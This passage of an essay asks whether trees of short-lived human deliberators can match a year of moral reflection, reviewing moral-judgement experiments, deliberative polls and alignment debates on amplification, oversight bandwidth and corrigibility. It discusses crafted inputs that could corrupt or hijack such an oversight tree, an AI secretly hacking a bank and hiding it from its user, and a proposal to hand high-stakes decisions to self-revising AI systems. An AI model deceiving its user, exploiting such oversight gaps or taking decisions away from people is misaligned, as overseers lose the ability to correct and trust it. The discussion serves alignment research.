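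The mother may also change. After a year of helping her aunt around the house, she may no longer think of her as a burden. The strangers could interview people who have cared for a difficult relative. Some would say it was the best thing they ever did, and others would say it ruined their health. The mother ought to hear from both groups, but neither can tell her which she would come to resemble.

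If the mother accepts the verdict as it stands, she will have to explain it to her aunt. She can repeat that the promise allows the move and that the flat is affordable. But if the aunt asks whether she would have sent her own father away for the same behaviour, the mother will have to work out the answer herself.

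## Do people judge better after longer moral deliberation?

Looking again helped in the aunt's case because there was something to find. But the mother could instead have spent the year collecting more quarrels and become surer that her aunt was hostile. If people's moral judgement doesn't usually improve with time, it matters much less that short episodes can't reproduce a year of thought. Researchers have tested whether moral judgement improves with time, but mostly over periods of seconds to days.

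### Testing judgement without an answer key

Researchers can't check moral answers against a known solution, so they measure things that ought to accompany good judgement. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* states the usual expectation that deliberation makes opinions more informed, consistent and durable. Psychologists also test whether people resist framing, which means giving the same answer despite changes in wording or order that they would themselves call irrelevant.

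A person can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. Someone who gives no weight to anyone born after 2100 could know the economics thoroughly, apply his view consistently and hold it for life, however people phrase the question. A failed test is more informative. If someone approves of a policy under one description and rejects it under another, at least one of those answers is mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

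Change of opinion is a weaker sign still, because people can change their minds for bad reasons. Averages can also miss these changes. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 before a discussion, and 6, 4 and 2 afterwards. The average is the same, but the first and last people have swapped places. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this reordering with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who switch. Here it is −1. If all three had moved up by two points, it would be 1. The correlation doesn't measure whether people's opinions improved.

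Some researchers measure the quality of a discussion directly, by scoring how well people justify their views and respect each other's. Even these researchers have no agreed threshold for a good score, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The framing test can expose a mistake even when no one knows the right answer. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave it to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. The third is like the second, except that a lever drops the victim through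 a trapdoor. Each participant rated the side-track case and one of the others from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

People who saw the side-track case first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly better than neutral. People who had just read about the push or the trapdoor rated it 4.2, slightly worse than neutral. Of those who saw the side track first, 24 per cent rated pushing and diverting the same, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw it second. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

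Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent against 54), so the instructions did affect their answers. But the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the other participants.

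Wording had a more striking effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800, so both save 200 on average. In this and a similar case, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, compared with 79 per cent when they were described by how many would die. Again, extra reflection made no detectable difference.

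A forced pause of 15 seconds is a poor substitute for a year of reflection, but many of these philosophers had been thinking about such cases for years. Of the whole group, 77 per cent knew the trolley problem, 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion about it, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. None of these subgroups was less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the side track came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it.

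The philosophers in the study weren't randomly assigned to their careers, and they answered within a minute or two. A philosopher writing an article on the subject compares the cases side by side and spends weeks on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that enough expertise protects people from order effects, and they don't expect that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a famous paper on the problem, would change her answer with the order of the cases. So the study leaves open whether slow work by experts is better. It does show that years of earlier thought don't reliably protect a quick judgement from order effects, so using experts for ten-minute episodes may not solve the problem.

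### Two minutes with an argument

Good judgement should at least respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported that time to think helps with this. Participants read about two adult siblings who have consensual sex, then read either a strong or a weak argument that this is morally acceptable. The strength of the argument made more difference to people who had time to reflect on it.

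*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares the original's title, reports two larger replications that did not reproduce this result. The replications gave 347 and 717 Czech students either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first, neither the time nor the strength of the argument affected the students' judgements. In the second, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to think.

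In another experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people maths problems with tempting wrong answers to prompt reflection. Those people then made more utilitarian judgements, meaning they more often favoured the option with the best overall consequences. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the 2012 findings, including one that repeated this experiment.

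Time limits don't seem to affect moral judgments much. In an experiment in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered moral dilemmas under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time and those who waited 45.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. More recent work suggests that the kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules, but no more sensitive to consequences.

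Even a reliable shift towards or away from utilitarian answers wouldn't show that reflection improves judgement, because only someone who had already decided which moral theory was right could count the shift as an improvement.

### What is left of a weekend's discussion?

Political deliberation lasts longer, and people do it together. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, discuss balanced briefing papers in small groups, question experts, and then fill in the questionnaire again. On 26 of the 47 proposals in the questionnaire, many Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes. By the end, the two parties had moved closer on 20 of those 26, and on some proposals one party's opinion had shifted by about 40 percentage points.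 A control group of 844 people, who only filled in the questionnaires, hardly changed their views.

A year later, according to the educational site PolicyEd, most participants had gone back to their old policy views, but their interest in politics had lasted. Participants who had previously paid little attention to politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote and to know which party controlled Congress.

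Opinions lasted better after a later event in which more than 500 people discussed election rules by video. The organisers asked them again about three months later, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| View | Before | After the discussions | Three months later | Share of the change that lasted |
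|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felons should get the vote back when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Parties should not be able to challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| States should audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Congressional primaries should use ranked-choice voting | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |

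The organisers conclude that the changes largely persisted, which is generous given that most changes in the table had shrunk by about half after three months. They also report only policy changes that were still significant at that point, so the summary leaves out any that had disappeared.

It's unclear whether people judged worse after they went home. The weekend may have improved their judgement, and a bitter election campaign may then have undone the improvement. Or they may have been swayed by a friendly group and later returned to their own opinions. We can't tell which explanation is right from how long their new opinions lasted. If the first is right, short episodes have one advantage, because people can write down their verdicts on Sunday afternoon, before the kind of news coverage that someone reflecting for a year would keep reading can affect them.

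### Would another day help?

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, studied 19 forums that lasted between one and four days. They measured consistency across a group instead of opinion change. Participants ranked statements about an issue, such as "the road is damaging the reef", and then ranked the available policies. For each pair of people, let *c* be the correlation between their views on the statements and *p* the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The pair's inconsistency is

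|c − p| / √2.

If two people largely agree about the facts and values (*c* = 0.8) but hardly agree about what to do (*p* = 0.1), their inconsistency is about 0.49. If they disagree about both (*c* = −0.5 and *p* = −0.4), it is only 0.07, because their disagreement about the facts and values explains their different conclusions. The group's score rises as these inconsistencies shrink, so agreement alone doesn't raise it.

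Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and taking part raised a typical person's score by a little over 0.11, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. In one forum, 12 people spent four days discussing the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, and the group's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, both deliberating groups improved, while the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28.

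Longer forums did not do better, although Niemeyer and colleagues had expected them to. The estimated effect of length was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. This finding is weak, because 17 of the 19 forums lasted three or four days. Time at the start for participants to get to know each other and agree on rules for the discussion helped most. However, *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a follow-up with 22 cases, notes that the earlier data couldn't cleanly separate this effect from that of how the groups expected to vote. A group can also score well when its members share a mistaken assumption.

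Citizens' Initiative Reviews, which began in Oregon, allow a rough comparison of longer and shorter deliberation. In each review, a panel of 20 to 24 citizens studies a measure that voters will soon decide on. The first four panels met for five days, and the later ones for three and a half to save money. Members of the longer panels reported changing their opinions more, by an average of 1.42 points against 1.12 on a five-point scale, and felt surer that they had learned enough, but they didn't rate their process as clearly more rigorous. The comparison is rough because the longer panels studied different measures in earlier years, and because most members reported their original opinions from memory after the event.

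Citizens' assemblies can go on for much longer. The one in British Columbia spent most of 2004 on the province's voting system. There is usually no similar assembly that spent only a weekend on the same question, so we can't tell from the result what the extra months added. Researchers have also tended to measure what participants learned and how far their opinions moved, and for a long time largely overlooked the quality of the deliberation, as Lindell observes in *Internal dynamics at work*.

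No study seems to have randomly assigned people to spend either a few days or many months on the same moral question, or compared continuous thought with the same number of hours split into separate sessions. The evidence supports the view that a few days of well-organised discussion usually make a group's opinions more consistent, but it gives no reason to think that a few extra seconds or minutes of private thought do much. The value of the woman's tenth month, compared with her first, is unknown.

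### How a long thinker can go wrong

More time might even do harm, for instance if the order in which a person meets the arguments decides where she ends up. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the side-track case came first, compared with 46 per cent when it came second. They didn't find this effect again in 2015 (59 and 62 per cent), so it may not be reliable. If it is real, it is a serious problem for extended reflection. A principle that someone adopts in January because of the order of her reading list will influence how she judges every later case, and by December it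 will seem well supported.

She can read the economists before the philosophers or after them, but she can't do both for the first time. With fresh judges, the organisers could assign half to each order and see whether their answers differ.

Longer thought also gives people more time to rationalise. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* reports an experiment in which people showed less moral hypocrisy when a second task took up some of their attention. Its explanation is that excusing one's own behaviour takes much more mental effort than disapproving of other people's. If the woman suspects that concern for future people would oblige her to give away half her income, she has a year to find reasons why it wouldn't. Someone who judges only one of those reasons, like the stranger who considered the family's promise to the aunt, has nothing to gain from accepting it.

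Longer deliberation can also entrench a view. After six months, a writer has probably told her friends what she thinks and drafted three chapters, and would be embarrassed to start again. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three ways of running a discussion in Geneva about the political rights of foreigners. People changed their minds most when they didn't have to take a position at the start. But these participants learned nothing measurable, their discussion was poor, and the group influenced them more than in the other formats.

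Groups that deliberate for a long time have their own problems. Niemeyer and colleagues recount that near the end of the British Columbia assembly, members came under pressure to join a consensus to give the assembly more influence on the coming referendum. Groups of like-minded people may also polarise, moving towards a more extreme version of the view they started with. Suppose six people each know two arguments for discounting that nobody else in the group knows, and all six know the same argument against it. After they talk, each person knows twelve arguments for discounting and still only one against, and is understandably more confident, but only because of who was in the room. The Dallas weekend had the opposite effect on most of the divisive issues, probably because the organisers mixed the parties and balanced the briefing papers. Fresh judges who work alone avoid group pressure,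 but they can still receive one-sided summaries.

Fresh judges still make the mistakes that everyone makes on first reading. In a tree of short episodes, everyone who answers a sub-question sees the wording its writer chose. If the question about the disease says how many people will die, a thousand judges working separately will mostly prefer the gamble. The remedy is to write the question both ways and give each version to different people. With 50 philosophers on each version, about 40 would choose the gamble in the group told how many will die and about 16 in the other, a difference that is easy to see. One person can't run this check on herself so easily. When the philosophers met a second case with the opposite wording, their answers moved closer to an even split, presumably because they remembered the first. Once the two groups have disagreed, someone still has to work out which answer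 to trust, and asking more people won't settle that.

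## Can episodes pass on understanding without passing on corrupted values?

Fresh people can catch a mistake that a long thinker no longer notices, but only if nobody has already passed the mistake on to them. Short episodes protect people's values because each person stops before anything has much time to change them. But a tree of such people can't match a year of thought unless they tell each other what they have learned, and a message that can convey an insight can also convey an error or a piece of manipulation. Messages short enough to be harmless may leave out what makes long thought valuable.

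### One safe page at a time

In an online discussion of Christiano's ideas, one defender sketched an argument that a system made of many short-lived copies of one sensible person could be safe. Its premise is that hardly any page reaching the copies from the outside world could corrupt the person's values within an hour. If a copy with sound values reads a harmless page, he should write a harmless page, so the next copy is safe too, and so on through the whole system. The defender meant this only as an example of how an argument for safety might go, and would have wanted much better evidence before running such a system.

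Whether the starting assumption holds depends on what else is in the world. The defender accepted that other powerful reasoners could write a page that corrupts its reader. A critic replied that a powerful reasoner might not be necessary, because someone with a model of that particular reader could find such a page by fairly crude trial and error.

The critic also worried about the pages the copies write for each other. One copy might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany, change his values because of it, and sincerely pass it on. If this were a fluke, the organisers could run the system several times and compare the answers. Repeated runs wouldn't help if the person is prone to this mistake, either by temperament or because living for an hour among copies of himself is so strange.

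Even rare flukes matter in a large tree. If each of the 19,531 people in the six-level tree described earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a corrupting message, the chance that at least one of them does is 86 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it is still 18 per cent. A bad message from the bottom has to get past six readers to affect the final answer, and any of them might reject it. A mistake near the top is worse, because someone directly below the root writes the questions for a branch of 3,905 other people. If he has stopped asking whether future people matter, nobody below him will consider it either.

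The system could also undermine its own starting assumption, that the pages in its questions come from a world it hasn't influenced. Once it publishes an answer, people will discuss it, and some of what they write will end up in the next set of questions. Someone could even ask the system a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to write a page that corrupts its readers. The defender thought this was the biggest problem for the argument, and had no good reply to any of the critic's points.

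The critic doubted that anyone could argue rigorously for the safety of such a system without a deep theory of how philosophical reasoning works and when it goes wrong. Nobody has such a theory for the woman who reflects for a year, yet people would still give her conclusions some weight. If the aim is only to be safer than she is, the case for short episodes doesn't require a proof, but it does require some reason to think that thousands of exchanged messages are less dangerous than her year of reading.

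### Ten words or a whole chapter?

The obvious precaution is to limit what each person sees. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains that readers of Christiano's work could form two quite different pictures of this precaution.

In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as she has time for. In low-bandwidth oversight, she can receive only inputs from a fixed list, which is short enough for others to check in advance how she responds. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. These are tiny amounts of information:

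| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| An image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

At a minute each, checking 10⁸ inputs would take about 830 working years, which a large organisation could manage. Checking 10³⁰ would take over 100 trillion times the age of the universe. The limit also has to cover everything a person sees at once, because five answers with 10⁸ possibilities each can combine in 10⁴⁰ ways.

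People can still work on long documents under this limit, because they can pass material to each other without looking at it. Someone can ask a colleague whether an argument mentions a date, and get back a yes or no. Christiano defends the idea with a game in which two debaters disagree about a picture that the judge can't see. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on, until the judge looks at a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. His defense is less convincing when the debaters disagree about which of two similar-looking people is in the picture. Most of us can tell such people apart but can't say how, so an honest debater wouldn't know what to claim.

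Saunders points out that with high-bandwidth oversight, one corrupted copy can easily corrupt others, and every extra copy is another chance for this to start. But with low-bandwidth oversight, people can't use judgement that depends on seeing the whole task, so somebody has to work out explicit rules for the reasoning beforehand, including rules for evaluating philosophical arguments. A person with plenty of context might make a sensible decision without such rules.

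Saunders also warns against counting evidence for one version in favour of the other. Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, so his optimism shouldn't be counted as support for the version in which sensible people read and discuss chapters, however plausible that version seems. The same warning applies to moral deliberation. The 100-word answers in the six-level tree are already well past the size that Christiano thought was probably unsafe. He was thinking of systems that grow far more capable, so a committee of ordinary people could perhaps tolerate longer messages, but anyone who relies on longer messages can't also claim the security of short ones.

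One compromise is to let a small high-bandwidth tree write the rules for a much larger low-bandwidth one. If each person has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of starting a disaster, a tree of 10¹⁵ people has only a 0.1 per cent chance of one, while a tree of 10²⁰ people would produce about a hundred on average. But a corrupted small tree could hide an attack in the rules, which could then corrupt whoever checks them. The small tree also has to be clever enough to write good rules.

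### Can people learn to stay correctable in small pieces?

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The winners, listed in *Prize for probable problems*, all discussed dividing work into small pieces. Saunders won $2,000 for explaining the two kinds of oversight.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a tree can be unsafe even if nobody in it ever sees anything harmful. Any tree that is useful for general questions can probably carry out any computation, as the clerks who simulated a brain could. An attacker might therefore find an input that makes the whole tree run the attacker's program. Langlois compares this to a hacking technique that strings together fragments of a program already on the machine instead of adding new code. Saunders added that showing people less could make such attacks harder to notice, because a reader who sees only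 ten words of a manipulative essay won't recognise the manipulation, even though ten words can't corrupt her.

The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai (2018) for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the surrounding discussion. Corrigibility is roughly the disposition to be helpful while leaving people in control, so that they can correct mistakes. Christiano relies on it because he doesn't expect to give a machine a complete and accurate list of human values at the start.

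Wei Dai argues that if a request is split into tiny pieces, nobody can use the skill a good assistant brings to it. A good assistant forms a picture of the person asking, uses it to work out what she means, and balances what she asked for against her moral views and her ability to stay in control. He can't explain most of how he does this, and like the translator in Christiano's own example, he needs to see the whole of what he is working on. Language is also often ambiguous, and people who see only a few words may not realise it. Wei Dai therefore expects the system to take everything too literally.

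Christiano suggested that a system which loses an ability in this way could learn from outside experts instead. Wei Dai replied that the same problem arises with the experts. If the system consults them about large pieces of work, it risks corrupting them and then learning their corrupted views, but if it asks only about small pieces, it won't learn enough. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

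The discussion includes an example of how splitting a question between groups can lose understanding. Suppose one group answers "What does the user want?" and another then answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" If the first group reports that the woman gives future people half the weight of present ones, the second will look for the best policy under that weighting. It has no reason to ask whether she is still making up her mind, or to avoid policies that she couldn't reverse. Christiano agreed that this was a bad way to decide what to do. He would tell the second group that the report is only a best guess about her values and ask what to do given that guess, so the group could still suggest consulting her.

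This counts somewhat against Wei Dai, because a few extra words restored what the split had lost. But people have to remember to include those words, or something like them, in every sub-question. Christiano, for example, thinks nobody in the system should ask for the fastest way to make toast without also asking about the drawbacks.

Christiano's main answer is that Wei Dai expects too much of corrigibility. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make money and it secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that she would object. Wei Dai had treated this as a failure of corrigibility. Christiano calls it incompetence, and would call the system incorrigible only if it hid the hack because it knew she would stop it. He hopes to start with people or machines that don't deceive anyone in this way, and expects them to get better at understanding users as more copies work together. Wei Dai accepted that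 he had misunderstood the term and added a note to his essay. Christiano considered the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection. Stuart Armstrong (2018) objected in *The limits of corrigibility* that nobody could yet ensure even that an AI system's answers are accurate, and Christiano agreed that corrigibility "has definitely not been pinned down yet".

His answer is reasonable for an assistant that makes money or toast, since its user can notice a mistake and complain. It is less helpful for moral reflection, where the greater worry is a sincere mistake that changes the standards people would use to notice it. Christiano granted that corrigibility wouldn't settle whether deliberation can avoid value drift, and that moral progress might fall behind other kinds of progress. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay suspected that people who see little wouldn't be competent and people who see a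 lot wouldn't be safe, and thought it was an open question whether people who see some amount in between would be competent and safe enough.

### An argument about people who don't exist yet

Suppose that the tree is working on the nuclear waste store, and someone at the bottom comes across this argument:

- Nobody can have a duty to someone who doesn't exist.
- People who will live a thousand years from now don't exist.
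- So nobody has a duty to protect them from our waste.

The argument uses "doesn't exist" in two senses, though it is persuasive because both premises sound true. Plausibly, nobody has duties to people who never exist, such as characters in novels, but the people who will live near the waste store just don't exist yet. If that were enough to cancel a duty, it wouldn't be wrong to hide a bomb in a nursery and set it to kill children born next year.

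The organisers let each person see about ten words. One stranger receives "Can anyone have a duty to someone who doesn't exist?", thinks of Sherlock Holmes, and answers no. Another receives "Do people born in the year 3000 exist?" and also answers no. A third sees the two answers and confirms that the conclusion follows. All three have answered sensibly and nobody's values have changed, but the tree has reached the terrible conclusion that nobody can have a duty to people born in the year 3000. This is the kind of over-literal mistake that Wei Dai predicted, because only someone who sees both premises can notice that the meaning of "exist" has shifted. The person at the root may find the conclusion suspicious, but he can't tell what it rests on without asking another round of questions.

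If people have an hour and send each other 1,000-word essays, they can read five in about 20 minutes and compare the premises themselves. Many will notice the trick, and anyone who thinks of the nursery can add it to the essay for the next reader. But some will be convinced, and they will probably restate the argument more persuasively. If each of the six readers between the bottom and the root has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the argument and passing it on, the chance that all six will do so is 26 per cent. If each reader's chance is 50 per cent, the chance for all six falls to under 2 per cent.

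The tree has one advantage over the woman with a year to spend. If somebody finds the mistake later, the organisers can delete the essay that introduced it and give the work that relied on it to new people. The woman can reject the argument, but she can't easily undo its influence on how she read everything else that year. But someone still has to find the mistake, and the people who accepted the argument may have stopped looking and moved on to asking how much money the cheap store would save.

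**Independent branches.** The organisers could also give the original question to five branches that can't communicate, and accept whatever most of them conclude. If each branch has a 20 per cent chance of falling for the argument, a majority will fall for it about 6 per cent of the time. But voting increases the risk if each branch is more likely than not to fall for the argument. And because everyone in HCH is a copy of Hugh, all five branches may fall for it together.

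Voting also removes good ideas if they are rare. If each branch has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the nursery, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent, but the chance that most do is only the same 6 per cent. A process that keeps only what most branches find will therefore lose many of the unusual insights that make a year of thought worthwhile. The organisers would do better to send an unusual idea to the other branches for testing, but then the branches would be exchanging messages again.

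This idea fits into a fairly safe message. "Is it wrong to hide a bomb timed to kill children born next year?" is 14 words long, not far above the size that Christiano thought was probably safe. The other branches can consult their own reaction to the case, so they don't have to trust the sender or read a persuasive essay. A manipulator could still send a misleading series of cases, so each branch should also look for its own cases that point the other way.

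That works when a single case exposes the flaw. But if the woman rejects an argument because of tacit knowledge from months of reading, her successors must either take her word for it or read much of the same material, which exposes them to whatever influenced her.

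## Must short episodes match long reflection, or only do well enough?

Her successors face that choice only if they have to finish what she started. Supporters of decomposed deliberation have suggested two other jobs. A team of short thinkers could try to be as capable as an expert without resembling a long thinker, or it could protect the conditions in which real people do the long thinking themselves.

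### As capable as an expert

Commenters on Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) disputed the comparison with long thought. The piece proposes that researchers practise getting useful help from AI systems that know more than their supervisors. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, so Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that an ordinary owner might do just as well if he could study the law for a year, and that amplification offered hope of something similar.

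Wentworth objected that amplification adds more people but doesn't give anyone more time, and he saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble a person thinking for a long time. Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Someone who considers 300 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and cares about 20 features such as safety and price, has 180,000 things to check. They could spend years on this, or they could send a copy of themselves to check each one and have other copies combine the results. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems can be divided, and Cotra agreed.

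Shah said the comparison didn't need to be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only a large team of copies of a non-expert to be as capable as an expert. He said the long thinker mostly helps people imagine how that might work. Wentworth found this more sensible. Christiano hoped HCH would work well enough for people to think of it as a human thinking for a long time, but said nobody knew whether it would.

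Shah's standard is looser than requiring the same answers, but still demanding, because the team has to make up for an expert's years of immersion. This is somewhat easier with contracts, because the law is written down and an experienced lawyer can assess the result. Moral questions have no recognised experts for the team to match.

### Leaving the reflection to real people

In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future civilisations* (2019), Christiano said he used to think an AI system had to know exactly what people want over the very long term. He had already come to think that if it respects their short-term preferences well enough, they can "course correct" later. In his view, it mainly has to understand what they mean by staying informed and in control.

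This gives the short thinkers a different job. Suppose a government proposes the cheap waste store. Under the original plan, the 12,000 had to work out how much people in the year 3000 matter. Now they only have to check whether the store would prevent anyone from changing the decision later. They would ask whether engineers could remove the waste in 200 years, whether a later government would know where it was, and whether the builder has left anything out of its report on leaks. A tree could answer these questions well without making any progress in ethics. The woman and everyone else could keep reflecting, and move the waste if they concluded they should.

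Christiano later sketched a way to score an AI system that protects people while they think. For each hour, a person looks at who he actually became and estimates how much of what he valued was lost in the change. Much later, when people are wise enough, they also score what the system achieved. The overall score is the product of all these numbers, so many good hours can't make up for one in which somebody is killed and replaced by a robot. Small losses also compound. If 0.01 per cent of the remaining value is lost in each of the 8,760 hours in a year, only about 42 per cent is left at the end.

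A short episode is easily long enough to judge a single hour, and the judge only has to notice tampering, not decide what anyone should value. But someone who judges hour by hour could miss a slow change whose steps each seem fine, or count an honest change of mind as a loss. Christiano himself thought the method had many problems.

He also hopes AI systems could earn money and provide security for people, so that rivalry doesn't rush or distort people's thinking. He imagined people deliberating like this for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but admitted this might not be realistic.

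### Decisions that come before the answers

Wei Dai doubts that people can safely postpone so much. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways that AI could turn out well despite this:

- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI systems.
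- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Wei Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or use simulations of people.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before humanity settles space, and people reflect for thousands or millions of years.
- AI systems remain under their users' control and keep them safe until they find the answers, and enough users care about finding them.

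HCH belongs with the third, and Christiano's later position is close to the fifth. Wei Dai thinks competition and poor coordination make it hard to reach any of them without something going wrong.

His objection to the fifth is that an AI system can't protect people's thinking without taking a position on some philosophical questions. Suppose the woman's AI assistant finds an essay that would change her mind about discounting. She should see it if it makes a good argument, but perhaps not if it is only persuasive. The assistant has to tell the difference before she has finished reflecting. It can't safely let her choose either, because describing the argument might be enough to persuade her.

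Shah replied that the assistant could hold back questions like this until it and its overseers had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. But developing such a theory is itself philosophy, and Wei Dai expects machines to be less reliable at philosophy than at technology, where experiments reveal mistakes. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he writes that defending people against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more. Shah remained optimistic, but he admitted that he had no good arguments for his view and removed it from his newsletter.

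Competition makes waiting harder. If companies sell AI systems that do what customers ask, some customers will want to use them to make their own present beliefs permanent. A company could refuse, but then its staff would have a lot of power over everybody else's values, and Wei Dai worries that this power would corrupt them too.

Another commenter asked whether philosophy has to go that well. They suggested that solving it well enough for a pretty good future may be fairly easy, and that only the best possible future requires complete answers. Wei Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. It seems fair to read the argument as the commenter did, as a reason to put more effort into philosophy because a lot of value is at stake, but not as showing that a good future is out of reach without that effort.

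How well short episodes must do therefore depends on how often real people would go wrong if they were left to reflect. In a later exchange, Wei Dai and Christiano both guessed how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation would lose, though neither had much to base a number on. Wei Dai guessed that it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed roughly 20 per cent, with half of that due to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid.

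### People who might never be ready

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai argues that extra time wouldn't make people safe. He objects that the term "long reflection" makes a shortage of time sound like humanity's main problem. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. He also thinks they are easy to manipulate and treat morality partly as a contest for status. He hopes they can fix these flaws, because humanity has made moral progress over very long periods, but he doesn't think anyone understands how that happened.

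If a person can reflect for a thousand years and still go badly wrong, then it is a weaker objection to short episodes that they fail to match her. But short episodes rely on people with the same flaws. Working anonymously for ten minutes may help a little, because it offers little chance to gain status, but it won't make anyone better at philosophy.

Toby Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He would like the long reflection to last thousands of years, and he is encouraged by the progress people made over the last three thousand years, often in terrible circumstances. He wasn't fully convinced by Wei Dai's list, and wasn't sure how to make clear sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. Ord would also make humanity reasonably safe before it begins the long reflection, whereas Wei Dai expects it to be safe only once it has largely corrected itself.

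One commenter compared reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone finds 2 and 7, then searches for a century without finding another. A stranger could tell him a factor he missed, or could hypnotise him into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. A good process of reflection has to accept the first influence and resist the second. Another commenter saw a difference, since a number has the same factors however someone looks for them, but if a person's true values are just whatever she would reach by a process she endorses, there is no separate answer to check her conclusion against.

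In 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a conversation with Wei Dai that discusses whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy or well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, they could use short deliberation to correct mistakes made in long deliberation, and vice versa.

### Handing the decisions to machines

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, makes a very different proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought. Because of human moral failings, he wants AI systems eventually to make most high-stakes decisions and to revise their own values as they consider moral arguments. He expects them to become more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster.

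He would hand over power only to systems that were trustworthy, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to change their minds, and that had a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company. Critics worry that people would lose their say, or that whoever built the systems would seize power. He replies that people could keep control of the resources near Earth, and that governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan. He would also make an early handover reversible, but notes that humans have sometimes locked in bad institutions too. That is true, but people who keep power can still hand it over later, and getting it back would require the AI systems' co-operation.

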